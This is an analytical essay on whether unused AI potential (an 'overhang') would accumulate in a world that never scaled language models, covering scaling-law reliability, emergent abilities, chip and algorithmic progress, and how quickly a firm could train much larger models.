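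Finally, a forecast is most reliable close to the training runs it is based on. The DeepMind team noticed that the relation between compute and the best loss bends slightly, so projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) showed that the usual error bars are too narrow outside the tested range. In the table, the predictions from the 2022 and 2024 constants, which come from largely the same experiments, differ by only 0.01 for Gopher but by 0.11 in the last row. That is as much as the whole gain predicted with the 2022 constants for a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. The Delphi forecast extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the runs it was based on. A firm in the quiet timeline that jumped from GPT-4's size to GPT-6's would be extrapolating more than 30 times further.

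### Nobody would know the law

In a world that never scaled up its models, a scaling law could hold without anyone knowing it, because no theory supplies the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues mention mathematical results for simpler cases in which both exponents would be about one half, but when they trained and measured hundreds of small models, they got 0.34 and 0.28. A model a hundred times larger would have a tenth of the size-related loss if the exponent were one half, but about a fifth at 0.34.

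The experiments use far less compute than the models whose performance they predict. In one of its three methods, the DeepMind team compared models at nine fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 used. The cloud companies in Manheim's story could afford this in 2021, but they lack a reason to do it. Baidu's researchers had done related work without any programme to build AGI. The hobbyists' accidental discovery might persuade an executive to try a larger model, but the executive would still not know what loss to expect from spending a billion dollars, or how to divide the money between parameters and text. A company that made the same estimate of that division as Kaplan's group could waste three quarters of its compute.

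So the unused potential in the quiet timeline can exist without anyone knowing how large it is. The late starters would have to run the small experiments first or make their jump with only a rough idea of the result.

### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

People pay for a model's abilities rather than its loss. If those abilities improved in step with the loss, a scaling law that predicts loss would also predict ability.

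Jason Wei and colleagues challenged this in 2022 when, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts, they coined the term "emergent abilities" for skills that seem absent in smaller models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. Many readers took this as evidence that nobody can forecast abilities. If small models all score zero on a task, their scores don't show when larger ones will begin to succeed.

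Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, succeeds in about 0.1% of tries. At 80% per token it succeeds in 11% of tries, and at 95% in 60%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score.

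Schaeffer's argument offers a way to forecast the jump, provided that somebody trains the intermediate models and measures them finely enough, but it does not make the jump harmless. For anyone who depends on complete answers, the ability really is missing at one model size and present at another. A hospital, for example, cannot use a discharge plan in which only half of the tokens are right.

Researchers have since built such measurements. One method, PassUntil, has a small model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, so that researchers can measure and extrapolate even a tiny chance of success. Another method trains small models specifically on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and uses the results to predict the scale at which it would appear without that training.

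*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) has some of the best evidence that a model's loss determines its ability. The paper trained models of several sizes with various ways of stretching a limited dataset. For tasks that small models almost always fail, such as school mathematics and programming, it measured the probability a model gave to the text of the correct answer. For easier tasks, mostly reading and common sense, it counted correct answers. In both groups, the results of all the runs fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, however the model had reached that loss. This is less surprising for the harder tasks, because loss and the probability of the correct answer both measure how well a model predicts text.

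Other results are much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on individual tasks and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models that differed only in weight decay strength could have similar pretraining losses but perform differently after further training on a task, and in some groups a model with a lower pretraining loss did worse.

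The disagreement is partly about what people are averaging. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes loss as smooth in aggregate, while performance on single tasks can improve steadily, level off or get worse with scale. It trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard formula. But the forecasts start from scores that models have already achieved at earlier points. If nobody had trained anything larger than GPT-3, there would be few such scores for the abilities that matter, and none for running a telecom company's customer service for a month.

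### Equal losses, unequal models

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the best ones, but late in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released figures for the best ones too. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If this is right, ability follows loss, and a firm can learn most of what it wants to know from a scaling law.

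He matched levels of loss with what models at those levels could do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These numbers are on a different scale from DeepMind's, because loss depends on the test text and on how a company divides it into tokens. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well the measure still tracks the usefulness people perceive in models, and says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's chart has dates there, so it cannot show whether the losses matched what a scaling law would have predicted.

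Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. He is the same Jared Kaplan whose group published the law of 2020. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and then explains that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, in the description in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The fullest set of his figures in the press is in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report:

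| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so the 0.279 figure does not show that Claude is the better predictor. The useful comparisons are between models from the same company. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

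SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. The loss hardly moved across these models because it measures the result of pretraining, which OpenAI had hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was a larger pretrained model, but it lacked the long reasoning of the o-series.

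A defender of latent ability can reply that o3's gains, like much of o1's, came from elicitation. But in that case, a model with the same loss could score either 127 or 149, depending on the training that followed. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

Even the lower bound is rough. One of Anthropic's unreleased models from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, but scored 177.4. Over longer periods the two measures move together. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Anthropic's best internal model of November 2026, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.225 and the score rose from 130 to 186.3. But the relationship between them is unsteady. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early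 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Capability scores have not sped up to match.

### What lies waiting

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's chart, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on its loss axis. His claim is hard to dispute. Researchers could predict years ahead that loss would keep falling with scale, but nobody predicted that groundbreaking mathematics would begin at 0.76 on that axis. OpenAI could add that label only after it had trained the model and seen what it could do.

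According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki expects models with a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 to have new abilities for which no tests exist yet. He adds that nobody knows the lowest loss the text allows, and that close to this floor a small drop in loss could bring a large gain in intelligence. The floor is the E in DeepMind's formula, and its estimated value rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when other researchers refitted the formula to the same experiments.

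Manheim is right that the potential is latent when it is measured by loss. A firm with a known method, enough text and a set of smaller runs to extrapolate from can predict roughly the loss it will reach for a given budget, and the prediction would be the same if nobody had spent that money for ten years. A quiet world would have fewer of these smaller runs and probably a worse method, so the potential would be smaller than in the real world, and people would know less about it.

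Scaling laws predict a model's abilities less well than its loss. A much larger pretrained model will very likely be more capable on average than a small one, and that general gain is available to whoever trains it. But no scaling law so far predicts which tasks the model can do, or how well it will do them once someone has turned it into a product. The firms in Manheim's 2027 scenario need models that act as agents for long periods. Hardly anyone in that scenario pays for post-training, so the firms would have to develop most of those methods themselves. They would spend billions on a model whose loss they could roughly predict, but its abilities might fall well short of the "GPT-6 level" he gives them or go beyond it.

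## Whether unused potential builds up while nobody scales

An unused budget is available immediately, but the other parts of an overhang (cheaper computation, better methods and more usable text) take time to build up. Manheim's second premise is that they keep building up while nobody trains large models.

### The falling price of a GPT-4

We can use his own prices to calculate how fast the improvement has to be. GPT-4 cost about $100 million in 2023, and he has a model of that size costing several million dollars in 2026. If the cost fell to $5 million, that would be a 20-fold gain in three years, or about 2.7-fold a year.

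Whether better methods count towards this gain depends on what "size" means. If it means the number of operations in training, only cheaper operations help. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, doubling about every two years, GPT-4's training would still cost $36 million in 2026. For chips alone to bring that down to $5 million, computation per dollar would have to double about every eight months. Manheim credits cryptocurrency and commercial demand for chips with much of the fall in price, but on this reading they would have to lower prices far faster than chipmakers normally do. If "size" means a model as capable as GPT-4, methods and data count too, and his $5 million price is much easier to defend.

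DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was at least as capable as the original GPT-4, and its final training run used no more than a quarter as many operations. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5.6 million at two dollars an hour. Meta had used eleven times as many hours, on more powerful chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's chips peak at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at the usual 30 to 50% of peak, the run used 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

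The $5.6 million figure excludes failed runs and experiments. DeepSeek also achieved it after companies had been scaling for years, so it had chips designed for AI data centres and could build on methods that others had tried in large models. The quiet firms would need to reach a similar cost without those chips or methods.

### Who pays for the chips

Different customers paid for the technologies that make up a training chip. When a factory learns to print smaller transistors, phone makers buy much of the early output. Gamers paid for the graphics chip, a processor that does thousands of simple calculations at once, and Nvidia earned more from games than from data centres until 2022. These purchases did create a hardware overhang. In 2012, researchers trained the neural network AlexNet on two gaming cards, which had become powerful enough for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

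Training GPT-4, however, took about 25,000 chips working together for three months. A run like that needs stacked memory beside the processor, packaging that joins the two, circuits built to multiply large tables of low-precision numbers, and fast links between chips. Phones and games need little of this. Supercomputers and some graphics cards used stacked memory before the AI boom, so the technology would exist in the quiet timeline, but AI companies paid for most of the growth in its production.

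Cryptocurrency mining would not supply the missing hardware. Bitcoin miners moved to special-purpose chips around 2013, and those chips cannot train a model. Ethereum miners did buy huge numbers of graphics cards, but Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, several years before the firms in Manheim's scenario begin to scale. Each card in a mining rig also works almost independently, so miners had no reason to pay for the fast links between cards that large training runs need.

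Customers who run models are a better source of demand, because running a model also requires fast memory and the right circuits. Businesses in *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* pay for quick responses, high throughput and reliable service, but their models are small. A model halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a logarithmic scale has about 16 billion parameters, which take up 32 gigabytes at two bytes each and could fit on one data-centre chip from 2020. A cloud company could serve millions of customers with such chips, each working separately, without buying the equipment that joins thousands of them into one training system.

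The quiet firms' one advantage would be cheaper chips. AI companies have bid up chip prices since 2022, and without that demand Nvidia would have to accept thinner margins. But the discount would not grow from year to year, and it would shrink once several firms placed large orders at the same time.

### Licences for ASML's machines

Manheim relies on ASML's licences to solve the supply problem. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the company and its suppliers spent about twenty years bringing them to mass production. A licence would give a competitor the right to copy the design, but not the mirrors, which come from the German firm Zeiss, or the engineers who know how to make the machine work. Nvidia, one of his licensees, has no chip factories. If the licences dated from around 2022, new manufacturers seem unlikely to be adding much capacity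 by 2026.

The licensees would also need customers. In the real world, the pandemic chip shortage turned into a surplus during 2022, and memory makers cut their investment. The AI boom then gave them a reason to expand again. In Manheim's world that boom has not started, so companies would be building factories several years before demand justified them. Cheaper printing machines would lower only part of the cost of a factory and would not help with packaging.

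### Overhangs in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. He drew on 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries, most of which record costs and production. He was looking for a technology that progressed steadily, paused for an outside reason, and then grew rapidly back to its earlier trend because its inputs had improved, but he found no good example.

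The land speed record came closest to showing such a buildup. It rose little between 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and 1963. Meanwhile, armed forces paid for the development of the jet engine. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stopped just short of the old trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* measures four of the jumps by jet-powered cars at 12, 13, 25 and 13 years of progress at the earlier rate. Measured against a single straight line through the whole history, however, no jump exceeds ten years of progress.

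Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved whether or not anyone was trying to break the land speed record. Heninger contrasts this with AI, which is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's AI processors. He expects progress in these chips to slow if AI companies stop buying them.

Two of Heninger's other cases look like overhangs but have causes inside the technology. Optical cable capacity stalled and then caught up with its trend because the next generation required three changes at once. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and found another. Heninger sets these cases aside because he is interested in the effects of AI policy. They are closer to Sandberg's kind of overhang, in which everyone is waiting for an idea, than to Manheim's, in which nobody is interested.

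He looked at alcohol production, which the United States banned in 1920 and allowed again in 1933. He found no usable figures for its cost, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. He also considered nuclear power, whose costs were falling in the 1960s before tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Its supporters hope that looser rules would make reactors ten times cheaper, but nobody expects them to become a million times cheaper, as they would if the old trend had continued unseen for sixty years.

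Readers offered warships as a counterexample. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships until 1936, and by one dataset the US Navy's tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. One reader argued that aircraft had improved so much during the treaty years that the carriers built in the war were far more powerful than anything the treaty had held back. Heninger examined tonnage figures for many countries from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, perhaps one for the Italian, and none for the other great powers. He then learned that the figures mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and were off by a factor of ten in places. He also judged that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation, and he kept his conclusion.

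That seems right for tonnage, which mainly measures how much a government decided to spend. Tonnage corresponds to the billions that Microsoft and Google leave unspent in Manheim's story. The improvement in aircraft is better evidence for his premise, but aircraft, like jet engines, had other buyers.

Heninger's search can't rule out an overhang in AI. Outside events rarely halt a whole technology and then let it resume, so even several hundred graphs included few cases where an overhang could have appeared. Where he did find catch-up growth, someone else had paid for the input. On that evidence, the quiet firms would get better transistors, because phone makers pay for them, but could not count on better memory, packaging and links, which AI companies paid for.

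### How fast methods have improved

Methods have improved much faster than chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. In their formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. They fitted the formula to 1,324 results without using dates or training compute. Using this scale, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. At that rate, better methods alone would cut the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 from $100 million to less than $500,000 in three years.

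Some of this progress comes from post-training, which people neglect in Manheim's scenario. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o1 by post-training alone, and o1 scores 0.51 higher on this scale. That is nearly a year's progress, since the best models have been gaining 0.55 a year.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some used far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more. Even so, Anthropic surpassed Grok 4 with models that used less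 than a fifth as much training compute.

It would be easy to conclude that a quiet world needs only clever researchers. But the compute in a final training run is different from the compute that went into finding the method. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers without computers cannot find out which of their ideas work. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

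software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so a world with a tenth of the researchers and a tenth of their compute would make progress at a tenth of the speed. A sixfold yearly gain would shrink to 1.2-fold. With the same number of researchers but a hundredth of the compute, progress would run at about an eighth of the actual speed, or 1.25-fold a year. These figures probably understate what a small field could do, because its researchers would still have the easiest discoveries left to make. The formula is also a simplification, and nobody has tested it on a world without large models.

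AI systems now do part of the research too. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computers. If nobody had scaled, researchers would have neither the helpful models nor the additional computers.

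### Gains that appear only in large models

Some methods help small models little and large ones a lot. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Together, three that work at any size cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. Based on a survey of earlier research, the team attributes a gain of 10 to 50 times to the transformer at large scale. Josephson estimates that methods dependent on scale may account for about 99% of the total historical gain.

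The experiments cover only small models, and the team sorted most methods into the two groups by reading the literature. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in small models they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remainder came from switching from an older design that reads text one token at a time to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain averages 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain averages 1.5-fold.

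These findings support Manheim's argument in one respect. The transformer already exists in his world, so anyone who trains a large one would get its full advantage at that scale, even if nobody had tried for years. The same is true of any other method that researchers have already invented and written down.

A method's value can go unnoticed while models are small. In 2019, researchers introduced multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. They tried it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. It might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but make training four times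 as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that sells small models could reasonably decide that the 10% saving is not worth the trouble.

Davidson asks whether AI could keep improving its software on a fixed stock of computers. He argues that scale-dependence matters little to that question, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows only slightly in that time. In his example, a year's improvement measures about 3.3-fold on the new, larger model and 2.5-fold at the previous year's scale. But a quiet world would stay at small scale for many years, so the shortfall would compound.

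He had also argued earlier, as Josephson recounts, that researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to show whether a method will work at scale. Microsoft or Google could afford such experiments in almost any year, but in Manheim's scenario they would have no reason to run them, because their customers want small models that answer quickly.

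### What small models can supply

Companies that sell small models would still improve them. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much small models have gained from public research. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with many combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-4. At that size, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

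Data contributed a 1.51-fold gain a year and model design 1.24-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives 1.88-fold a year, or about 44-fold over six years.

Better data is the input most likely to accumulate in the quiet timeline. People would keep writing web pages whether or not anyone trained on them, and publishers unaware of AGI would have less reason to block web crawlers. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were starting with scrapes of the whole web and training separate programs to pick out the text that improved models. A cloud company selling a text generator would have a good commercial reason to do the same.

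Patel and Han doubt that these gains carry over fully to large models. Poor text crowds out good text in a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model can absorb almost everything. Its developers may therefore do better with a huge mixed collection than with a small, carefully filtered one that has to be repeated dozens of times in training. So the easiest improvement for quiet firms to make could matter least when they scale up.

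The low figure for model design is misleading in a different way. Patel and Han think this work was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible at all. As models and clusters grow, the numbers that guide training can become extremely large or shrink to almost nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Engineers found most of these problems by running into them. A firm that had never trained a large model would have to solve many of them during its first attempt.

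### How much potential survives

These rates give a range of 2026 prices for a model as capable as GPT-4, starting from a 2023 price of $100 million. The chip rates are still assumptions. The last column gives the three-year gain in orders of magnitude.

| Assumption | Methods and data, per year | Chips, per year | Gain in three years | Price in 2026 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
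| Methods improve as fast as in the real world | 6-fold | 1.4-fold | 590-fold | $0.17 million | 2.8 |
| Methods improve threefold a year instead of sixfold | 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 74-fold | $1.4 million | 1.9 |
| Only the gains seen in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.88-fold | 1.4-fold | 18-fold | $5.5 million | 1.3 |
| Only the gains seen in small models, 2012–2023 | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 9-fold | $11 million | 1.0 |
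| A tenth of the research, and weaker demand for chips | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 3-fold | $33 million | 0.5 |

Manheim's price is surprisingly plausible. Training a GPT-4 would cost $5.5 million in 2026, assuming normal progress in chips and that the gains Patel and Han measured in small models also apply to a model two million times larger.

The starting price is too low, however. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for $100 million using methods that came from years of scaling, and a world where nobody scaled would not have had all of them in 2023. If that world's methods had become 1.5 times as efficient each year since 2020, instead of 2.5 times, the same model would have cost about $460 million in 2023 and $50 million in 2026.

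If chips and methods depend on demand from large AI projects, the potential grows 3 to 18 times over three years instead of 590 times, which is between a sixth and a half as much in orders of magnitude. The quiet firms would still have their money, and one with $5 billion to spend in 2026 could buy the equivalent of 900 GPT-4s at $5.5 million each, or 100 at $50 million each, if it could get the chips and data centres in time. By the old naming convention, a hundred times GPT-4 is a GPT-5, and 900 times is about halfway from there to a GPT-6. A full GPT-6 for that money would require methods to have improved more than fourfold a year since 2023, starting from OpenAI's price, while hardly anyone was training large models.

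## How fast one actor could turn the potential into capability

The price of a training run covers only the months in which the chips are in use. A firm without chips must buy them, find somewhere to put them and wait for delivery. The quiet firm that spends $5 billion in 2026 gets the equivalent of 900 GPT-4s. Better methods and data supply a factor of 6.6, so the run needs about 137 times as many operations as GPT-4's, or 2.9 × 10²⁷. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, one H100 does 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. To finish the run in that time, the firm needs more than 900,000 of them, which cost about $28 billion at roughly $30,000 each.

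Manheim's third premise is that a firm can quickly convert unused means into capability, and his fourth is that one firm, or a few, can do this alone. Both depend heavily on how long it takes to get that many chips working together.

### From decision to product

A firm planning a large jump first trains small models to learn how to divide its compute between model size and training data, and what loss to expect. The largest of DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments in 2022 used 3 × 10²¹ operations, which 100 H100s would finish in about 21 hours. A rich company could repeat a study of that kind in a few weeks.

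Some problems don't appear in small models, so the firm would also want trial runs at a tenth and a hundredth the size of the final run. On the full cluster, these add little time, because a run a tenth as large takes nine days instead of 90. The firm can also do them on the first racks to arrive while it waits for the rest. Engineers who have never trained a large model will have to repeat some of these trial runs, and perhaps restart the final one.

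Pretraining GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. A firm can do the same training with half the chips if it takes twice as long.

The time post-training would take is harder to estimate. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after extensive safety testing that Manheim's firms would skip. But OpenAI already knew how to train a model on human preferences. It made models trained that way the default for its customers in January 2022, twenty months after GPT-3, and didn't release o1 until September 2024. After finishing the large model, Manheim's firms would still have to discover much of what OpenAI learned over those years.

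If an actor already has the chips and nothing goes seriously wrong, six months to a year seems a realistic time to go from the decision to a product, for a model that predicts text well and follows instructions. An agent that can run a company's logistics would probably take longer.

### Redirecting, renting or building

A company can get a cluster fastest by redirecting chips it already owns. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that leading companies could keep increasing their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their chip purchases slowed, by giving training a larger share of the chips they had. This works only until training has taken all the chips that can be spared from serving customers. Manheim's cloud companies own many chips, but not the fast links that large training runs need. If one of them had 100,000 H100s and could connect them, it could do about fifteen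 times as much training computation in 90 days as GPT-4 required.

Renting is nearly as fast but suits only small runs. Cloud companies let customers book hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months, sometimes at a few hours' notice. That is enough for about 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of GPT-4's training. xAI tried to arrange the training of Grok 3 on Oracle's cloud, then decided buying its own chips would be faster. Renting at this scale is hardly an option for Microsoft and Google, since they are cloud providers themselves.

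The remaining option is to buy and build computing capacity. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the wait at each level of investment. The figures in the last column are based on one H100 per $30,000, running at 40% of its peak for 90 days. The exception is the first row, which uses the 10²⁴ operations that a renter can get. Newer chips would raise the figures in the other rows severalfold.

| What the firm has to do | Investment | Wait | GPT-4s it could train in 90 days |
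|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | 0.05 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year | Up to 5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 15 |
| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 50–150 |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 1,500 |

The $28 billion order falls in the fourth row. Manheim allows about a year between the 2026 models and those of early 2027, but Epoch AI estimates two to three years for that much hardware, before any training begins.

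A GPT-6 by the old naming convention, with 2 × 10²⁹ operations and no improvement in methods, would need 64 million H100s, worth close to $2 trillion, for 90 days. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Jaime Sevilla and others, who judged a run of this size technically feasible by 2030 if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year. That is faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (twofold a year at their peak) or genome sequencing grew after 2008 (3.3-fold a year). Manheim's firms would have to increase the size of their runs ten-thousandfold in one year.

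xAI is the best evidence for a quick release. Musk announced the company in July 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It installed more than 100,000 H100s in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, while projects of that size usually take one to two years. So a rich newcomer can overtake every other developer in training compute in under two years. But the chips were already in mass production, and xAI could hire people who had trained large models elsewhere. Grok 3 also used only about twenty times as much compute as GPT-4.

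Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait, though it says the figure could be as low as four months. It expected the growth of AI computing to slow as a result, but the total shows no sign of this so far. Capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The companies now adding capacity placed their orders and broke ground well in advance, which the quiet firms have not done.

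### Why the money comes in stages

Getting the spending approved adds to the delay from chips. Investors could in principle fund a thousandfold scale-up at once, but Epoch AI expects them to fund about a tenfold scale-up at a time, see what the new model earns, and then decide whether to continue. A thousandfold scale-up costs at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows beforehand what the result will be worth. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

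Manheim answers that Microsoft and Google use their own cash and need no investors. But a finance director faces the same uncertainty as an outside investor, so this helps less than it seems to. The uncertainty would be greater in the quiet timeline, because for most of the period nobody has sold anything much larger than GPT-2. Going from $5 million to $5 billion in tenfold stages takes three rounds of buying, training and selling. At about a year per round, the $5 billion model would arrive in 2029.

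Large companies sometimes skip stages. In 2020, Google's sister company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for self-driving cars that were years from making a profit. A determined chief executive could probably go straight from $5 million to $500 million, which is a small sum for Microsoft. The next step, a $5 billion run, is doubtful because it requires tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and years of construction.

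### A forecast of a hundredfold jump

Something close to this situation arose in 2020. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute, and the companies that could afford to build much larger models had not tried. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones feared that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with "timelines measured in months".

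Jones argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could easily afford a billion dollars for a much larger GPT, since each was spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Executives only had to stop treating language models as blue-sky research and start asking when they would become profitable. Jones also thought that OpenAI had paid far more than necessary for its computing. Based on their speed and price, gaming cards could in theory have done the work for a fortieth of the money, though he suspected that other bottlenecks would prevent anyone from saving that much.

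The compute estimates show what happened instead.

| Model | Made public | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 68 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | About 5 × 10²⁵ | 160 |

Jones was right that the money would come, but it took longer than Jones expected. The first announced model that clearly used more than a hundred times GPT-3's compute was Gemini Ultra, almost three and a half years after Jones wrote. GPT-4 may have reached that level earlier, since the top of its estimated range is 103 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had finished pretraining it by August 2022, so the jump took at least two years.

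He had listed several of the obstacles himself. By his estimate, the chips for GPT-3 amounted to 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. One project a hundred times larger would therefore have used up a whole quarter's sales, and several at once would have had to wait for production to grow. Working out how to connect 500,000 chips instead of 500 might also have taken more than a few months. In the best paper available at the time, researchers expected the scaling trend to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, only about three times GPT-3's compute. A cautious executive who read it would have found little reason to pay for a hundredfold increase.

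Readers wondered why Google, where the transformer was invented, had not already trained such a model in private. One commenter answered that Google's researchers did not believe in scaling. According to the commenter, Google Brain wanted results it could soon put into products such as Google Translate, while DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece, modeled on the brain, and thought it had plenty of time. OpenAI had less money than either and was betting on scale because it could not win any other way. In the commenter's view, more money would not have helped its competitors, because they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

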